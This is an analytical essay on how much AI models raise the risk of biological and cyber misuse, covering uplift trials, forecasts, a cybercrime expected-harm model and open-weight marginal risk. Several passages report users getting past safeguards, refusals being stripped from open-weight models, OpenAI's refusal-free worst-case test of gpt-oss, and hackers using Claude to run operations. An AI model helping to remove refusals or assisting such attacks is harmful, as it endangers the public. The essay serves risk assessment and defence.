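The often-quoted ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 come from a different series of trials, in which PhD-level biologists rather than novices had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Opus 4.5 (2025), the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The internet-only scores below are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

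| Model | Score with AI | Internet-only score | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Critical failures with AI (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 | 5.8 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 the ratio hardly changed, but the gain in points grew by half. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, which raised the internet-only score and so held the ratio down. The extra time may also have helped people get more out of the AI, so the better model may not explain all of the larger gain.

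A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the procedure by itself. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just below the first threshold, but with only about ten people in each group, that is practically indistinguishable from 2.

In the next trial, 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). This would have met the earlier threshold of 4.5, but Anthropic now required an average below 1.8 to call the result notable, reasoning that the virus and the method were already published. The stricter threshold is defensible, because a protocol with four critical failures does not work. Still, a threshold that moves as models approach it gives poor warning. The change probably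 had little practical effect, since Anthropic already applied its safeguards against known biological weapons to the model.

The trial also shows how noisy such small comparisons are. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 reported in the same system card for the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, though every participant had 16 hours of working time. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

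In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They considered the results similar to those with earlier models.

Anthropic lists no new protocol trial for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, so there is no newer ratio to compare with 1.97. It relied partly on ratings from biology experts, who gave the model a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. Mythos Preview had the same median. Anthropic also had five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three teams, and the best of those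 three beat one of the plant disease specialists' teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, but it does not measure uplift, because every team had AI.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer computer-based tasks. Most of them completed one task, either with AI or without it. The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

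Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times.

One of the eight sets of tasks was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about problems that arise in virology experiments. Anthropic also gives the test to its models, and its results show how quickly AI's own scores have risen.

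| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with AI from mid-2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't mean that a novice with AI is as useful as an expert with AI.

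On many tasks, AI models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 percent. Novices could therefore gain a lot by learning when to trust the models, even if the models stopped improving. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices using AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have raised the novices' score.

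AI also made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where the internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect they removed much of AI's advantage by giving all participants the key scientific paper, which AI could otherwise have helped them find. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the human participants' version, so the result is hard to interpret.

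Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of the AI users did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly hindered misuse. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because exam questions look more like ordinary research than an attacker's request would, and people don't always mention refusals. The finding also provides little evidence about newer filters. In September 2025, Anthropic was applying its real-time biology filters only to the Claude Opus 4 family, and only 11 percent of participants had used Opus 4.

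### Why scores rise faster than completed laboratory work

Graders give partial credit, but a partly correct protocol will usually fail in the laboratory. A biologist who avoids 12 of the 18 critical failures has written a much better protocol than one who avoids eight, but neither protocol would work.

Steady progress on a graded test can bring almost no complete successes for a long time, followed by a rapid rise. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With the Opus 4.5 average of 5.8 failures, about one protocol in 1,100 would have none. With the Mythos Preview average of 4.3, it would be about one in 140, and with an average of 1.8, about one in seven. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures illustrate the pattern and are not estimates of what the models can do.

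Even a flawless protocol is only one stage of the work. Anthropic says that a significant gap would remain between a perfect score and carrying out the procedure, which is difficult even for experts. As with any attack that takes several steps, the chances at the separate stages multiply:

**P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ**

Each p is the chance that someone who has got through the earlier stages gets through the next one. In an invented example, amateurs who want to build a telescope have to design it, obtain the materials, make the mirror and assemble the parts.

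| Situation | Design | Materials | Mirror | Assembly | Finished telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 1% | 50% | 0.16% |
| AI doubles success at design | 80% | 80% | 1% | 50% | 0.32% |
| No AI, but an easier way to get a mirror | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 4.8% |
| AI and the easier way | 80% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 9.6% |

A trial that graded only telescope designs would show AI raising success from 40 to 80 percent. But among 1,000 amateurs, the expected number of finished telescopes would rise only from 1.6 to 3.2, because nearly everyone still fails at the mirror. If each success were catastrophic, even that increase could matter.

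The stage where people fail most has the most room for improvement. AI can raise the chance of a good design by a factor of 2.5 at most, from 40 to 100 percent, while success at making the mirror could in principle rise a hundredfold. We can therefore learn little from a trial of an easy stage about how much AI could eventually add. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, but everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, so there was little left for AI to improve.

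The 2025 laboratory trial also fits this account, because AI seemed to help novices get through more of the intermediate steps without more of them completing the core sequence.

### Ways around the hardest stage

The chain of stages can also make a project look harder than it is. An attacker doesn't have to follow the route that researchers chose for a trial. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, a trial of a harder route understates an attacker's chance of succeeding by the easiest route they can find.

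AI could help people find an easier route, but so far it does not seem very good at this. Experts who tested Mythos Preview complained that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simpler, practical ones. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. A novice would have trouble noticing that a plan was needlessly difficult.

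People can also retry a stage that fails. A stage with a 1 percent chance of success has about a 40 percent chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. But someone who repeats the same mistake gains nothing from the extra attempts, so a model that correctly diagnosed failures could be more useful than one that only wrote a good first plan.

Barriers can also fall for reasons other than chatbots. Anthropic points to cheaper genetic material, standardised kits and easier access to equipment. These changes also help people without AI, which raises the baseline, but they increase the harm that AI can add. In the telescope example, doubling success at design adds only 0.16 percentage points when mirrors are hard to make, but 4.8 points when they are easier to get.

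Automation may do the same for hands-on work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. A simulation omits many of the ways real experiments go wrong, so success there would not show that the practical barrier had gone. But if an automated laboratory could reliably carry out a model's instructions, the user's lack of skill would matter much less. The laboratory's owner could then act as a new safeguard by checking customers and turning down suspicious work.

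### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, asked people to make that judgement directly in a 2025 survey. It questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these median forecasts from the experts:

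| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza scenario with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

In the survey's influenza scenario, the experts estimated that AI companies' safeguards, combined with a law requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. Summaries sometimes mistakenly start from 1.5 percent, another of the survey's figures. The combined measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline, but these figures don't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone.

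The first condition was already true when FRI published the survey. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the test in April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5 percent.

A later FRI survey casts doubt on that reading. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who had forecast the laboratory trial about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had passed the virology test by then and this definition covers more events. The participants were different, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But a panel's forecast seems to depend heavily on who is on the panel and how the question is asked.

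Forecasts in the later survey varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, the range narrowed and their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the range may have narrowed partly because people moved towards the group.

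Parry and colleagues then asked what a more worrying trial would imply, one in which 25 percent of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5 percent did so without it. The median forecast rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk, which is reasonable if much of the risk doesn't depend on novices' skills. The survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and novices still have to get through other stages. For example, if a third of the baseline risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

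The increase in the 2025 survey isn't a pure estimate of AI's effect either. Experts who imagine AI passing a virology test early may also imagine faster progress in robotics or biological design, and raise their forecasts for that reason. FRI also compared medians, and the difference between two medians may not match the typical expert's own increase.

A decade without such an epidemic would hardly settle which estimate is right, because it would be likely under both. The chance of one would be about 97 percent if the yearly risk were constant at 0.3 percent, and about 86 percent if it were constant at 1.5 percent. The same forecasters' predictions could be checked against the laboratory trial. Their median prediction for novices with AI was 27 percent, and the result was 5.2 percent.

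## One formula applied to both risks: the threshold study of July 2026

A developer could in principle use the expected-harm formula to put hacking and biological misuse on the same scale. Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, open to any customer without strict filters, would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses. They give no figure for biology because they found too little evidence to support one. Their work shows which assumptions a ranking of the two risks would depend on, but it doesn't rank them.

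### The method and its nine attacks

The study builds on a six-step method from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. They then pick test scores that indicate how capable a model is, and ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts find plausible and multiplies the values together. This gives a range of yearly losses instead of a single number.

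Much the same team applied the method to hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the number of attempts, N, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They calculated the chance that an attack succeeds, P, by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

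| Attacker | Attack | Expected losses with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur working alone | Phishing a business and diverting its payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then demanding money | Higher |
| One to three people | Stealing passwords by phishing and selling them | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Higher |
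| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Highly capable state group | Disrupting a small power utility | Higher |
| Highly capable state group | Disrupting a large power utility | Higher |
| Top state hacking unit | Stealing secrets from a weapons maker | Lower |

In some scenarios, AI raised losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or each success more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In the ransomware scenarios, it drew more attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones, so it didn't seem to help criminals move up to bigger targets.

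These findings are tentative, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than it did, in places more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the other eight results are probably too low.

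The two decreases look especially doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. Where the baseline included a small chance of very high losses, narrowing the range alone lowered the average.

The results also describe older models. In late 2025, the best model in the study solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used. Anterola and colleagues report that the top score had reached about 93 percent by mid-2026. For a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the experts estimated losses well above the late-2025 level, with greater uncertainty.

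### How the $67.9 billion adds up

Anterola and colleagues adopt the structure of these models but not their estimates of AI's effect. They start from GovAI's figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assume how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those attempts would succeed. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. Of the 16 million extra attempts, 12 percent succeed, and each success costs $10,000:

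**80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year**

The other rows work in the same way.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
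| Ransomware against smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

About 73 percent of the total, $49.65 billion, comes from the first four rows, which cover common crimes that need relatively little skill. The advanced hacking ability that made Mythos Preview stand out matters only in the two rows for large companies. The 60 percent success rate in those rows comes from AISI's simulated company network, which the model took over completely in six of ten attempts. A model that never managed this would score zero in both rows, which would lower the total by only $18 billion, to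 $49.9 billion.

Anterola and colleagues call all of these inputs priors, meaning their own starting estimates. They chose the baseline numbers so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that the dominance of low-skill crime is a modelling choice and not a finding. The 20 percent rise in phishing is not based on a measurement either. The phishing trials show that AI makes personalised messages cheaper, but nobody has shown how many more attempts criminals make as a result. If the rise were 2 percent, the phishing row would shrink to $1.9 billion.

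The 60 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts on an undefended network. When Anterola and colleagues estimate the same probability by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, they get 8.4 percent. They don't resolve the difference. Using the lower figure would cut the two rows for large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The threshold study warns against using its numbers to decide whether to release a model. It firmly defends only one claim, that public access to the kind of model it considers would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. The total is $13.6 billion even at the low end of GovAI's range for cybercrime, and $135.8 billion at the high end. With the central baseline, the total would fall below $1 billion only if there were nearly 70 times fewer extra attempts than assumed. The claim is therefore fairly robust, although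 it is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

### Existing attackers get no help in the table

The table leaves out part of the harm that the formula is supposed to count, because it includes only the extra attempts. In the phishing row, the 80 million attempts that would happen anyway still succeed 10 percent of the time, as they did without AI, while the new ones succeed 12 percent of the time. If existing criminals used AI too and reached the same 12 percent, the calculation would be:

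**(96 million × 12% × $10,000) − (80 million × 10% × $10,000) = $35.2 billion**

This is almost twice the published figure for phishing. Making the same change in all six rows where AI-assisted attempts succeed more often would raise the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues define their success rates only for new attempts, so the table is internally consistent. But it implies that AI makes existing criminals no better at their current work. That is hard to reconcile with the scam workers who said they used ChatGPT every day, or the state hackers who used Claude to run most of their operations. Still, $164 billion is not a better estimate, because it assumes that every attacker uses AI and benefits fully.

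Other simplifications push the total up. A stolen password may later let a ransomware gang into a company, so the same chain of events can be counted in two rows. The model also applies its assumed success rates to the extra attempts, even if criminals have already exploited the easiest targets. However, AI agents that attack by themselves could raise the number of attempts by far more than 20 percent, because the number of human criminals would no longer limit it.

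The study also estimates how much harm would remain under different safeguards. With filters on public access, the added harm falls by about 42 percent, from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion. If only vetted customers can use the model, it falls by more than 99 percent, to $0.32 billion. But Anterola and colleagues have no measurements for either safeguard, and describe the numbers as targets for an audit. The calculation also assumes that people blocked by the safeguards can't get similar help from another model.

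### Subtracting what defenders gain

The $67.9 billion is gross added harm, because it does not subtract any harm that defensive AI prevents. Anterola and colleagues accept that this omission probably matters most for phishing and other common crimes, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. They therefore test what happens if defensive AI cancels part of the harm in the first four rows.

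| Share of added harm from common crime that defenders cancel | Remaining total per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Even if defenders prevented all the additional common crime, $18.25 billion would remain, nearly all of it from attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues conclude that defensive AI would bring the total below $1 billion only if it also worked against those attacks.

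However, the test counts defenders' gains only against harm from the extra attacks that AI brings, so the net figure can never fall below zero. Real defences also stop other attacks. A better email filter blocks messages that people wrote without AI, and repairing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it. On the study's figures, attackers' use of AI raises yearly damage from $500 billion to $567.9 billion. If defensive AI then reduced all of that damage by about 12 percent, the total would return to $500 billion and the net added harm would be zero.

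Nobody has shown that defensive AI achieves such a reduction. Murray and colleagues left defence out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Some of the $500 billion is spending on security, and better defences might increase that spending. But a 12 percent reduction may be possible, so we can't conclude from the study whether AI's net effect on cybercrime is harmful.

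### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biology, but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The main obstacle is a lack of information at some stages and a lack of materials or practical skill at others. They don't estimate the number of attempts, the harm per attack, or the overall chance of success.

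The study's main reason is that nobody has observed any of the three quantities for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that the study treats the number of attempts as effectively zero. No one has a success rate for the whole sequence, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no events to check their estimates against. In cybersecurity, by contrast, breach reports and tests on simulated networks can expose a bad estimate.

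The available tests don't fill this gap. Anterola and colleagues found none that met all three of their conditions: current models haven't mastered it, outsiders have validated it, and it covers an attack from beginning to end. Anthropic's protocol trials came closest, but the company runs them itself and others can't repeat them.

The structure of the calculation is uncertain too. When an attacker can choose among several routes, the chance of getting through a stage is higher than for any single route:

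**Chance of passing a stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)**

Each r is the chance that one route works. The formula assumes that the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, so three routes with a 1 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 3 percent. A model that includes only one of them would understate the risk threefold at that stage alone.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a future biological threshold might look like, but don't set a number. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Developers would apply stronger safeguards if, for example, at least a tenth of the simulated results showed AI doubling the chance of success. The improvement would have to come from the stages that need materials or practical skill, since models already do well on tests of planning. The rule would be cautious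 because it could apply even when most simulated results showed a smaller effect. But because it is based on a ratio, it wouldn't measure how many deaths AI adds.

The refusal is sensible, but the contrast with cyber is weaker than it seems, because the published cyber figure also depends on guesses about how AI changes attackers' behaviour. Cyber does have a real baseline, which keeps those guesses within some limits.

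### How deadly an epidemic would have to be

A rough comparison is still possible if we ask how harmful biological misuse would have to be to match the cyber figure. What follows is an illustration and not an estimate of the actual risk. It uses the 2025 forecasting survey, in which experts raised the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points if AI matched top virologists. It values each life at about $13.7 million, in line with the US Department of Transportation's official value:

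**$67.9 billion ÷ 0.012 ÷ $13.7 million ≈ 413,000 deaths**

So a rise of 1.2 points would match the cyber figure if the average epidemic of this kind killed roughly 400,000 people. If it killed 100,000, the survey's minimum, the added harm would be about $16 billion, a quarter of the cyber figure. If it killed a million, the added harm would be $164 billion.

The answer depends heavily on how much the risk rises and on the value assigned to a life. The last column uses $1.3 million per life, the value in Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of worldwide pandemic losses.

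| Rise in yearly risk | Source of the rise | Average deaths needed at $13.7 million per life | Average deaths needed at $1.3 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 2025 survey, AI matches top virologists | 413,000 | 4.4 million |
| 0.4 points | Later survey, AI gives novices a fivefold advantage in the laboratory | 1.2 million | 13 million |
| 0.1 points | Invented | 5 million | 52 million |
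| 0.01 points | Invented | 50 million | 522 million |

A typical epidemic may kill fewer people than the average of 400,000. If nine epidemics killed 100,000 people each and the tenth killed 3.2 million, the average would be 410,000. Most of the expected harm can therefore come from an event much worse than the usual one.

The comparison is crude in other ways. The 1.2 points may overstate AI's own effect, since the experts may have had other advances in mind too. The calculation leaves out lost output on the biological side, and including it would lower the number of deaths needed. On the cyber side, it leaves out deaths and distress. Using the net cyber figure would also change the result. If defenders cancelled half of the added harm from common crime, leaving $43.1 billion, an average of about 262,000 deaths would be enough.

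### Does severity decide the ranking?

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes could object that measured uplift hardly matters here. A pandemic might kill tens of millions of people, so even a tiny increase in its probability would outweigh a large amount of fraud. On this view, developers should be strictest about biology regardless of the trial results.

The arithmetic supports this objection. At $13.7 million per life, an epidemic that killed 10 million people would cost $137 trillion. The expected harm from AI would match the $67.9 billion cyber figure if AI raised the yearly chance of such an epidemic by only 0.05 percentage points, or one extra epidemic in about 2,000 years. No laboratory trial could directly measure a change that small.

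Existing trials cannot rule it out either. As another invented example, suppose that the chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills 10 million people is 0.03 percent a year without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same ratio as it did novices' success in the 2025 laboratory trial.

| Ratio from the 2025 trial | Change in yearly risk | Change in expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (observed result) | −0.006 points | −$9 billion |
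| 1.32 (later pooled estimate) | +0.010 points | +$13 billion |
| 2.62 (top of the 95 percent interval) | +0.049 points | +$67 billion |

The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the risk, and also with AI adding as much expected harm as the cyber total.

But severity alone doesn't determine the ranking. If AI made no difference to the probability of a pandemic, even the worst possible one would contribute nothing to added harm, so the objection still depends on uplift, though only a very small amount. The figures in the example also depend on a baseline of 0.03 percent, which has no evidence behind it. At 0.003 percent, they would all be ten times smaller. They also depend on the assumption that success at harmless laboratory tasks carries over in full to a real attack.

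A reasonable case for caution remains when each success would do huge harm and the probability of success is poorly known. The same reasoning applies to rare cybersecurity disasters.

### Cyber's own rare disasters

The $67.9 billion includes almost nothing for such disasters. The two most extreme rows cover attacks on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion per attack, and attacks that compromise systems across a country, at $10 billion per attack. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI hardly helps with either, so the two rows together add only about $10 million. They reason that AI would mostly draw less skilled people into attempting such attacks, and that nearly all of them would fail.

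As with phishing, this leaves out any help for attackers who are already capable. If AI raised the success rate of existing elite attempts by one percentage point, it would add $7.75 billion a year across the four elite rows, about 30 times the published amount. The baseline for these rows is also questionable, because it implies about six successful $3 billion attacks on infrastructure every year, and slightly more than one attack as costly as the highest estimate for WannaCry, $10 billion. If the baseline is too high, it exaggerates the effect of a given rise in success. But no row covers attacks that cost more than $10 billion, and this omission understates the effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own models, because experts find it hard to include rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average.

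The elite rows could be missing much of the harm from worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It estimates that AI would add billions of dollars in damage a year if it helped a quarter of moderately skilled attackers past the hardest step. That is many times the $0.25 billion that the threshold study assigns to all elite attacks. AI-driven worms are no longer purely hypothetical. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents make it possible to build worms that adapt as they spread.

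An attack on the electricity supply could be larger still. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. The report considers two ways of causing it, damaging equipment and triggering a blackout that spreads and lasts, and finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either one easy. The main limits seem to be operational, so a test of one hacking skill would be a poor warning sign for this kind of attack.

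Under the formula, even a $100 billion blackout counts for far less than a major epidemic. If AI raised the yearly chance of such a blackout by 1.2 percentage points, the added harm would be $1.2 billion. The same rise in the chance of an epidemic that kills 413,000 people would add $67.9 billion. Most of that gap exists because the calculation includes deaths from the epidemic but not from the blackout. At $13.7 million per life, every 7,300 deaths in the blackout would add $100 billion to its cost, but it would have to kill about 400,000 people to match the epidemic.

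## Open-weight models and the question of which baseline to use

Anterola and colleagues' estimate of how much harm filters can avert assumes that people blocked by one model can't get similar help from another. Open-weight models make that doubtful because users can remove the models' refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. Including these models in the baseline changes how much harm a new release seems to add and how much a closed model's safeguards can avert.

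### The framework of 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made marginal risk a standard term in the debate on open models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They use it to mean the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search, and they propose six steps for assessing it. In the table, the cyber column summarises their own analysis of AI tools that search software for flaws. The biology column gives their verdict on a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, who asked whether open models would give people access to pandemic viruses.

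| Step | Cyber: searching software for flaws | Biology: the paper by Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states find flaws automatically | Clear: untrained people obtain and make a pandemic virus |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | No analysis |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Partial: omits controls on buying materials |
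| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use of an open model | No comparison with the internet |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risks | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Proposes legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Assumes that defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | No analysis |

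Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in the cyber example to be low. They doubted that closed models were much safer, since a developer watching its users can't easily tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's. But when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found that open models already posed considerable marginal risk.

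The cyber judgement, from February 2024, is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six Firefox releases, the model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, so it isn't evidence of criminal use, but it weakens the assumption that defenders will stay ahead of attackers.

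Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The cyber study, by Seger and colleagues, didn't describe how common malware attacks already were, or compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, but it can't show by itself whether open models add risk.

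The disagreement is then about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further measures once research has shown that the marginal risk is significant. Waiting for that research makes sense when a maker can withdraw its product, but it is riskier with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The research has also been slow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

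The framework also does not settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh risks against benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits that would be lost under a stricter limit, such as outsiders' ability to check a developer's claims about an open model and safety research that requires direct access to a model's parameters.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

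OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which is of little use if an attacker can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing and were as good at biology or hacking as the team could make them. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

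OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed standard and a moving one. The fixed standard was the company's "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The moving standard was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

In biology, the worst-case version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety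 Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

The biology comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because the team didn't give rival open models the same extra training and tools. The hacking comparison is less informative because its only baseline was o3, so it doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to the abilities of existing open models. Both comparisons scored models working alone, and nobody knows how much a lead of 3 to 5 points would change a real attacker's chance of success.

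Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target" and lacking outside oversight. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. By then, the baseline included gpt-oss.

### How small additions accumulate

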